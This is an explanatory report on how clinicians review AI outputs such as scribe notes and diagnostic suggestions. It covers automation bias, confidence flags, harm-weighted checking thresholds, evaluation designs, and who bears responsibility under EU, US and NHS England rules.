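Uncertainty is also hard to express well in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which speakers generally preferred to express uncertainty in words, while listeners preferred numbers. In medicine, speakers also tended to prefer numbers, especially when the consequences were serious. According to the paper, however,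 a number from a machine can imply more precision than it has.

Coloured flags have the clearest effect on behaviour. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. The AI gave a probability for each finding and added a red triangle if this was at least 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 20% reported a finding when the AI's probability was 55% to 59%, and 48% did so when it was 60% to 65%. The evidence in the X-rays can't have changed that much between probabilities only a few points apart. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that reporting jumped by 24 percentage points at the cut-off.

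Readers may respond very differently to two outputs with nearly the same confidence score if only one is flagged, so the choice of cut-off matters more than the choice of format. A reasonable design would use a plain flag that names the check to be made and show the score only to readers who want it.

Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation format works. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a prototype chatbot that explained its decisions in several formats. The format affected their speed, mental effort and trust, but the study detected no effect on accuracy.

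### One score or several

More detailed scores have not helped so far. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, neither marks on individual words nor a score for each step of the reasoning made people more accurate.

There is a good argument for separating the causes of doubt. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that a genetic variant may be hard to classify because the published evidence is missing or contradictory. A better model cannot resolve that, and the variant may need a laboratory test. If the evidence is good but the model handles it badly, an expert could settle the question by reading the evidence. A single score for both cases would not show the doctor whether to order a test or ask an expert.

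The same distinction applies to a consultation note. "Audio unclear" means the doctor should replay the recording, while "patient gave two different answers" means she should ask the patient again. Two short labels like these would probably be more useful than a percentage on every word, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

### A threshold that depends on harm

Suppose an item in a draft is wrong with probability *p*, and the error would cause harm *H* if it stayed in. Without a check, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A check catches the error with probability *c*, so it prevents an expected harm of *p* × *H* × *c*. If a check costs *K*, it is worth making when:

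*p* × *H* × *c* > *K*, or *p* > *K* / (*H* × *c*)

The harm of an error and the burden of a check have to be measured in the same units. Suppose one check has a burden of 1 and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong drug dose has a harm of 100, the doctor should check any dose with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong, since 1 / (100 × 0.8) = 0.0125. If a wrong minor word has a harm of 2, the doctor should check it only when its chance of being wrong is above 62.5%. With a calibrated confidence score, this means flagging doses below 98.75% and minor words below 37.5%.

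No single cut-off can do both. Suppose a day's notes contain 100 doses, each with a 3% chance of error, and 900 minor words, each with a 5% chance:

| Rule | Items checked | Harm prevented | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything above 4% | 900 words | 72 | 900 | −828 |
| Flag everything above 2% | 100 doses and 900 words | 312 | 1,000 | −688 |
| Flag doses above 1.25% and words above 62.5% | 100 doses | 240 | 100 | +140 |

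The first rule flags every minor word and no doses, because the minor words are more likely to be wrong. The threshold therefore has to depend on the type of content, and the score only determines whether an item falls above or below it.

The threshold also depends on *c*, the chance that a check catches an error. If the hospital has deleted the recording and the doctor has to rely on memory, *c* might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which raises the threshold for checking a dose from 1.25% to 10%. The threshold rises because checking has become less useful, not because the dose is safer. Keeping the audio longer, or linking the dose to the prescription, would make more checks worthwhile.

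Reviewers also introduce errors. If a check has a 1% chance of turning a correct dose into a wrong one, the expected harm from these errors is (1 − *p*) × 100 × 0.01, and the threshold rises to about 2.5%. A careless check of very reliable software can therefore do more harm than good.

A threshold of 1.25% is hard to apply in practice because the score must be accurate at the very top of its range. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* checked items is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. A hospital would therefore need to check 240 high-scoring doses and find no errors before it could safely leave such doses unchecked. Until then, clinicians should check every dose. One senior doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* trusted AI to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or dose.

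The harm values are judgements, and they strongly affect the threshold. If a committee gave a wrong dose a harm of 10 instead of 100, the threshold would be 12.5%. Exact values are probably unnecessary, though. Pharmacists and clinicians could instead agree on three classes of content: items to check every time, such as doses, allergies and the side of the body for an operation; items to check when the score is low; and items that never need a flag.

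### What a flag should ask for

A flag that only signals low confidence leaves the reviewer to decide what to do. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of software that looks for pneumonia. When doctors disagreed with a suggestion marked high-confidence, some said they would seek another opinion or more of the patient's history. The doctors mostly took a low-confidence alert to mean they could ignore the AI.

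Another alert warned of unusual input, such as a child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert, but one doctor called it a nuisance and another had to read it several times.

Radensky and colleagues then tested the confidence alerts on 33 radiologists, each of whom read nine X-rays with alerts and nine without. The alerts did not improve accuracy, and the radiologists did not clearly prefer the version with them. Most of the predictions came from a real model, but the researchers altered a few to get the cases they needed. The test may have been too easy, because the radiologists' first answers were right on average for seven of the eight X-rays with unusually high or low confidence. The radiologists also saw the AI's confidence in both versions, so the alert only emphasized a number already on the screen.

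A more useful flag would name an action, such as "replay these ten seconds", "ask the patient" or "compare with the drug chart", and should not push the reader towards the AI's answer. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites a study in which advice phrased as an instruction led people to agree with the AI more than neutral information did. It seems better to use instructions to prompt readers to check.

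Instructions can also annoy people. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred optional, unobtrusive recommendations. A hospital could make checks compulsory for the most dangerous items and optional for everything else.

### When the AI should leave a blank

A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can make the software withhold an answer when its confidence is below a cut-off, a method called selective prediction.

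*Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* explains how to set the cut-off. Developers take cases with known answers and count the errors among those that score above a possible cut-off. They then calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and raise the cut-off until that figure is acceptable. For example, if 6 of the 300 cases that score above 90% are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be about 4%. A hospital that accepts no more than 3% would need a higher cut-off or more test cases.

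Raising the certainty cut-off for predictions leaves more patients without one. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* tested this on predictions of recovery after a first episode of psychosis. Accuracy rose as the researchers discarded more of the uncertain predictions, but fewer patients had a prediction that a doctor could use.

When an AI withholds answers it is unsure of, the cases left unanswered tend to be the hard ones. Suppose an AI would be right in 80 of 100 cases if it answered them all. If it answers only the 60 it is surest of and gets 92% of them right, it would have been right in only about 62% of the other 40. Withholding those answers helps if clinicians do better on these cases alone than with the AI's suggestion. If they would get 55% right alone and 65% with the suggestion, withholding makes care worse.

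People can also switch off an unreliable AI, but they tend to do it late. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), trivia teams could mute AI teammates that were answering questions on their behalf. Eight of nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points. In a clinic, mistakes made before the AI was switched off would affect patients, so it is better to decide in advance when to switch it off.

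A clinical note has to show where information is missing. If the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, the draft should contain a line such as "allergies: answer unclear, ask again". Leaving the line out would avoid inventing an allergy, but the omission would be even harder to notice than an invented one.

### Should clinicians judge first?

Many researchers recommend that clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means deliberately interrupting people so that they think a decision through. Some of the lowest rates of overreliance did come from experiments in which doctors answered first, but those experiments did not vary the order. Three others have, with disappointing results:

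| Study | Reviewers | AI's errors | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Natural | 90% accuracy | 91% accuracy |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | Natural | 82% score | 85% score |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students | Planted | 52% accuracy when the AI was always wrong | 65% accuracy when the AI was always wrong |

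The veterinary radiologists who judged first followed the AI less, reporting 65% of the findings it flagged compared with 71% in the other group. On findings where experts usually agree, they did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% accuracy compared with 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With 19 participants, such small differences could be due to chance. They fit the idea that judging first makes people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

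After giving their own answers, these radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560. That was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Judging first took no extra time, at about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, but participants found the AI less useful.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave US physicians written cases and a customized GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025. Whether physicians consulted the AI before or after making their own assessment, they scored higher than the 75% achieved with conventional resources alone. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it usually helped, and the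 trial provides little evidence of how well either order protects against errors.

In the trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answers did not fully prevent this. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software produce its answer from the case alone and keep that answer hidden until the clinician has finished.

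*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct and most discouraging test of oversight. Between October 2023 and May 2024, participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

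Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's answers did not prevent this, and the group that did so performed worse on the last ten recordings, though this gap may be due to chance. Their unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they were giving up right answers after seeing the AI's. Only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had got worse.

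Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. That could explain why these participants, nearly half of whom had no professional experience, changed their answers, while the veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, kept theirs. But experience made no difference within the heart-sound study, so this explanation may be wrong.

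Judging first has another weakness when the AI agrees with a mistake. The trivia teams gave an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates. When a team's answer was wrong and one AI repeated it, the team failed to take the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When the humans and an AI disagreed, the AIs' confidence scores were hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

Other forms of cognitive forcing have a mixed record. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites work in which people often found the measures that most reduced overreliance the most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

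Requiring clinicians to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer would be hard to justify on this evidence. Requiring it in a random sample of cases is more attractive because it adds little work, may help to preserve skills, and gives the hospital the unaided answers it needs to find out whether the AI is making its clinicians better or worse.

### Giving the reviewer something to compare

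Another approach is to make the AI's answer easier to check. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* describes a method that shows the doctor four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed the diagnosis the AI suggests, for comparison with the patient's X-ray. In the experiment, 69 physicians each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays with different kinds of help. The model's errors were real, but the researchers chose the images so that it was wrong on a third of them.

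| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and a heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four matching X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The matching X-rays may have helped a little when the AI was right, though the 5-point difference could be chance. They did not help when the AI was wrong, possibly because the doctor saw examples of only one diagnosis. If the AI wrongly suggests fluid around the lung, four pictures of fluid give her nothing that points to a collapsed lung. Adding examples of the second most likely diagnosis might work better, but the experiment did not include this.

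*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may explain why the best kind of help varies with the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people picture puzzles and another 80 logic questions from a law school admission test. AI models generated the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that 60% of those answers were right.

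| Task and help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles, written explanation | 84% | 16% |
| Picture puzzles, probability for each option | 76% | 38% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89% | 48% |
| Logic questions, probability for each option | 55% | 35% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's written explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. On the picture puzzles, explanations brought no gain, and the differences between kinds of help were not statistically significant. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check than a verbal argument, which a reader can compare with the question line by line. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations of picture puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy.

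Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Cohen and colleagues' experiments did not require participants to be clinicians, so the results are only a starting point for hospitals. They suggest that the evidence shown should suit the type of claim. A sentence in a note needs the recording, an X-ray diagnosis needs other X-rays, and a treatment recommendation needs reasons that the doctor can compare with the patient's chart.

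Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened on the picture puzzles if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the second-highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation used answers people had already given, so it did not test the policy in use, but it shows how overall accuracy can improve while oversight gets worse.

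### Testing a design before launch

*MDEF-AI* argues for testing the clinician and the AI together, because two systems with the same technical performance can lead to different results for patients, depending on how clinicians use them.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the clinician and AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the clinician alone. A hospital should require both, because meeting only one condition is too easy. In their last ten recordings, participants working with an AI that was always wrong scored 58%, which was better than the AI alone but worse than they did unaided.

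A hospital could run a small evaluation of the flags in an ambient scribe's notes by recording 24 consultations with standardized patients, half of them with speakers whose accents the software handles less well. Two people listen to each recording and correct the scribe's draft. They then put 20 errors into the corrected drafts, including wrong doses and missing symptoms. These should be errors the scribe made in these or other consultations, because invented ones may be too easy for the software to flag. The software must score the altered drafts in its normal way, so that some errors get no flag.

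Twelve experienced clinicians and 12 trainees each review all 24 notes, 12 with flags and 12 without, and can replay the audio. Each set of 12 notes has 10 errors. Half of the clinicians see the first set with flags and half see the second, so every note is reviewed with and without flags. The first two notes in each set should have no errors. The mammography experiment Sánchez describes similarly began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible.

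This gives 240 chances to catch an error in each condition. The evaluators would also track 10 correct statements in each set that carry a flag in the flagged version, to count how often clinicians wrongly change them. The results might look like this:

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the note (overreliance) | 120 of 240 (50%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| Right statements wrongly changed (underreliance) | 5 of 240 (2%) | 12 of 240 (5%) |
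| Average time per note | 90 seconds | 115 seconds |

Across 288 notes, the flags would have helped clinicians catch 36 more errors, but would also have led to 7 more wrong changes and two hours of extra work. That is 200 seconds of work for each extra error caught. If errors were a fifth as common in real notes, each extra catch would take about 17 minutes, which may be worth it for a wrong dose but not for a misspelt street name. The hospital should therefore also count errors by how harmful they are, with separate counts for flagged text, unflagged text and omissions.

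With these numbers, the true improvement in errors caught would probably be between about 6 and 24 percentage points. The range would be somewhat wider if a few clinicians made most of the mistakes. Results for trainees alone, or for one group of accents, would be uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the evaluation could reveal a serious failure in one group but not a modest difference. The evaluation would take each clinician about 40 minutes.

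The hospital should set its conditions for adopting the flags before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to emphasize whichever figure looks best. For example, it might require that clinicians catch at least 10 percentage points more of the errors, that wrong changes rise by no more than 5 percentage points, and that reviews take no more than 30 seconds longer.

### After launch

Clinicians cannot be relied on to notice when an AI gets worse, as the heart-sound experiment found. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect this, because they can follow results across many patients.

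A hospital could listen to the recordings behind 50 randomly chosen notes each month and compare each AI draft with the signed version. It would count the errors clinicians left in and the correct statements they changed, and split both counts by accent and by clinicians' experience. Fifty notes are too few for a reliable monthly figure for each group, so the hospital would have to combine several months of results. It could use logs to find how long clinicians spent on each review.

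The hospital can use the same notes to test the confidence scores. If the software gives 99% confidence to 300 items, about 3 should be wrong. If the hospital finds 9 errors, it should go back to checking all such items, because that many would be very unlikely if the scores were right. A sudden change in how often flags appear is an early warning that the microphones, the patients or the software may have changed.

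Planting errors in real notes would measure clinicians' vigilance most directly, but a missed error could harm a patient. Short practice sessions with old or simulated cases are safer, although clinicians will know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual.

Hospitals should also publish the results. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* recommends that studies report how often a system's output is uncertain, whether its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and which errors the AI introduces. It points to two reporting guidelines, DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics and CONSORT-AI for trials.

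## Who is responsible when the reviewer misses an error?

The clinician who signs a note is usually responsible for its accuracy, even though the hospital sets her workload and the developer designs the screen she uses to check the note. Official rules in the EU, the US and England all rely on human reviewers, but none clearly requires anyone to show that reviewers catch errors.

### One wrong word in a signed note

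Suppose a rheumatologist tells a patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The AI scribe writes "once a day", and taking it that often can be fatal. The rheumatologist signs the note after a quick read, another doctor copies the instruction into a prescription, and the patient falls seriously ill.

The rheumatologist knew what she had said and could have changed the word. But the hospital may have booked extra patients because the scribe was supposed to save time, and the developer may have left out a simple rule that would have caught a daily dose of methotrexate.

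How much blame the doctor, the hospital and the developer each deserve depends on the details. If the software flagged the dose and offered the right ten seconds of audio, and the doctor had time to listen, the failure is mainly hers. If she had 40 notes to sign by evening, the hospital made a careful check unlikely. If the screen showed "verified" beside the wrong dose, the developer gave her a reason not to check. More than one of these may be true, and a fault in the software does not excuse a doctor who never read the note.

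Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, writes that clinicians bear legal responsibility for the clinical note, while vendors control the design, model updates and data handling. Elsayed recommends that hospitals and vendors agree in advance who will monitor performance, correct errors, manage incidents and inform patients. The paper synthesizes earlier literature and reports no new data, so it does not show that such agreements reduce errors.

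### What a signature settles

There is a good case for holding the signer responsible. A signature gives the patient and the next clinician one person to go to. The rheumatologist was in the room, unlike the developer or the hospital's managers, so she is best placed to notice an error in the note. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to read carefully. Long before AI scribes existed, doctors also signed notes that other people had typed.

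NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending AI-assisted letters with a line saying that the letter has been "reviewed by the health or care professional who takes responsibility for the content".

The objection is that holding reviewers responsible blames them for errors they could not reasonably have caught. In experiments, trained and experienced clinicians often accepted plausible wrong outputs. Making the rheumatologist responsible gives her no more time and no better memory of the visit. It can also protect the organizations best able to prevent the next error. If every missed error is treated as one doctor's lapse, the hospital has little reason to change the schedule and the developer little reason to change the screen.

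The person who signs a note is responsible for correcting it and answering the patient's questions. But the signature doesn't explain why the error was missed, which hospitals need to know to prevent another one.

Suppose a hospital's doctors sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year. About 5% of the drafts contain a potentially serious error, roughly the share physicians reported at the University of California, Davis, and the doctors catch 80% of these. That leaves about 1,000 signed notes with a potentially serious error. If one doctor misses half of the errors while colleagues with similar notes miss a fifth, the problem is probably how she reviews them. If nearly everyone misses about a fifth, disciplining one doctor will change little, and the hospital should look at the workload and the display. The hospital has to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to tell which is the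 case.

The doctor who signs a note does not necessarily pay for any harm that results. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier lacks sufficient cover, a claim may fall on the NHS trust or primary care provider. These organizations have a non-delegable duty of care, which they cannot pass to a supplier, but they may be able to sue the supplier afterwards. NHS England therefore advises them to set out each party's liability in the contract.

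### Checking everything takes longer than the scribe saves

In the University of Cincinnati's *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?*, Elsayed calls for a person to check that the text is exactly what was spoken, and to do this for "the entire text, not just for the first couple statements".

That would take far more time than scribes save. The study that Kuhn cites found a saving of only 16 minutes per eight hours of care. At 240 words a minute, reading a transcript as long as those of Nolan and Burke's student interviews takes about nine minutes, or two and a half hours for 16 patients. Reading also would not show whether the transcript matched the speech. Listening to all 16 recordings, at 14 minutes each, would take nearly four hours. Many real visits are shorter than these interviews, but reading 16 transcripts a quarter as long would still take 37 minutes.

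Elsayed's paper recommends a less demanding approach, in which hospitals set a minimum review before signing, for example of the medication list, problems, plan and key negatives such as "no chest pain". If this took 30 seconds a note, it would use half of the 16 minutes. The review would give the rheumatologist a good chance of catching the methotrexate error, but she could still miss a symptom that the scribe had left out of the patient's history.

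Staff could more realistically do the narrower check on every note and the full check only on a random monthly sample. Listening to 50 recordings of 14 minutes each would take them about 12 hours, plus the time to compare the notes.

Doctors have time to check an AI scribe's notes only if the hospital doesn't fill all the time the scribe saves with more patients. When the UK government promoted these tools, it cited shorter appointments and the chance to see more people in emergency departments. Hospitals should subtract the time a proper review takes before they count the savings. A scribe may still be worth buying if little time remains, because the doctor can look at the patient instead of typing.

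### EU law names automation bias but does not yet apply

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product laws, including those on medical devices.

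The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. The provider, usually the developer, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, a term that appears in the article.

Being aware of the bias is much easier than catching errors. Planted errors misled the Pakistani physicians despite their AI training. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and describes no test to measure it, though a regulator might read "effectively" as a demand for test results. The article requires a second person to confirm the output only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and allows exceptions even there.

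Article 13 requires providers to give users instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight. It doesn't require them to report how many errors users missed in testing.

Hospitals and schools that use a high-risk system also have duties as "deployers". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no limit on workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, criticizes the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. It finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the rheumatologist's case, that context includes the 40 unsigned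 notes.

The oversight rules may not cover her scribe, because it may not count as high-risk. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs a third-party assessment. Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that most commercial AI devices in radiology seem to meet this condition. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, or may fall into a low-risk class that needs no third-party assessment.

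The rules for medical devices could also change before they apply. The July law requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, because product law already gives equivalent protection. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, the Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to put AI requirements into medical device law.

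The position is clearer for grading. Point 3(b) of Annex III lists AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning (Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*). Software that scores clinical examinations fits this description, and software that gives practice feedback may too. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page says such systems can affect a person's career and ability to earn a living. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on these systems but are not law.

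A provider can avoid the high-risk label for an Annex III system if it documents why the system poses no significant risk. A company that only transcribes examinations might try this, although omitting a question from the transcript can lower a student's mark. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will also require schools to tell students that AI is helping to make decisions about them. Students need to know this to challenge a mark based on a faulty transcript.

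A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Developers often replace the AI models in their systems, which may end the exemption, but the law does not specify whether a new model always counts as a significant change.

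Of the duties that already apply in December 2026, the closest to oversight is Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July law weakened this duty and added that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### In the US, the chance to review can replace regulation

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The possibility of human review is therefore part of why the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate these products as devices.

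The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the law. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing. Developers should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways.

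Under the FDA's guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its advice and automation bias increases under urgency. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

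A heavy workload can leave little time for even a routine decision. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume the intended user will have "sufficient time and training", but a developer cannot control how many patients a hospital books. The guidance states only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to show that independent review is possible. Such a test might show that doctors understand the explanation but not measure how many wrong recommendations they accept.

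The FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares doctors a list of inappropriate alternatives, but if the software has wrongly ruled out the right option, the doctor has to think of it herself.

This guidance concerns recommendations, so it matters for a scribe mainly when the scribe suggests diagnoses or orders. The methotrexate error was a false record of what the doctor had said.

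A separate 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, covers decision support in certified health-record systems. From January 2025, it required developers to let users see information about the purpose, training and testing of predictive tools. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these transparency requirements, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on them. Even the original rule did not require evidence that clinicians used the information to catch errors.

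### England asks for a check every time

Under NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, users are "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what they add to the record. They must check the scribe's notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review, and correct errors before the notes enter the record. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

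NHS England also lists overreliance as a risk that organizations need to reduce, and tells them to train users and audit clinical documentation. It says their monitoring data should be independent of the manufacturer's. It also suggests that training could include competence assessments, which might test whether clinicians find errors in a draft.

Audits are the closest this guidance comes to requiring evidence that review works, but NHS England does not tell organizations to count the errors that clinicians miss. An auditor who reads only the signed note would see a complete, fluent instruction to take methotrexate daily. To find the error, the auditor would need the recording, which organizations may delete once the clinician has signed the summary, although NHS England allows them to keep recordings longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

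Medical device law also applies. NHS England says a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device if qualified users can easily verify the text. A product that uses generative AI to summarize probably is one. Features that make the output harder to verify can also turn a product into a device. Suppliers on NHS England's scribe registry need at least the lowest class of device registration, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have submitted the required evidence.

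Patients can also catch errors if they know about the scribe and see the note. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that clinicians must tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session and respect a refusal, but do not need explicit consent. Data protection law gives patients a right to have inaccurate information corrected. While the organization considers a request for correction, the patient can also ask it to restrict its use of the data, which prevents it from deleting the data.

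The patient on methotrexate might notice "once a day" in a letter and ask the hospital to keep the recording. But the request would come too late if the hospital deleted the recording when the doctor signed the note. Sending patients the note promptly and keeping the recording for a few days afterwards would make their right to a correction more useful.

### Evidence that review works

The rules differ in legal force and in how close they come to asking for evidence:

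| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No explicit requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Law that already applies | None, only support for AI literacy |
| US exemption for decision support | Law that already applies | None, only software intended to make review possible |
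| FDA guidance | Non-binding | Usability testing in some cases |
| HTI-1 transparency rule | Removal proposed in December 2025 | None, only information about the software |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Guidance, alongside device and data protection law | Audits, but no required count of missed errors |

Organizations may therefore treat having a reviewer as enough. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organization chart as proof of human oversight. A hospital's log of signatures is little better as evidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over it.

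*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's suggestion to move from human oversight to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit it for democratic review and approval.

A public vote would be excessive for a scribe, but it would be reasonable to require the hospital to publish the share of serious errors its clinicians miss under normal workloads. Small clinics would struggle to run this test alone, so vendors or health services could test each product in several clinics and share the results. The rheumatologist would still have to correct her note and explain the error to the patient. But if the figures showed most of her colleagues would have missed it too, the hospital could not plausibly treat the error as hers alone.
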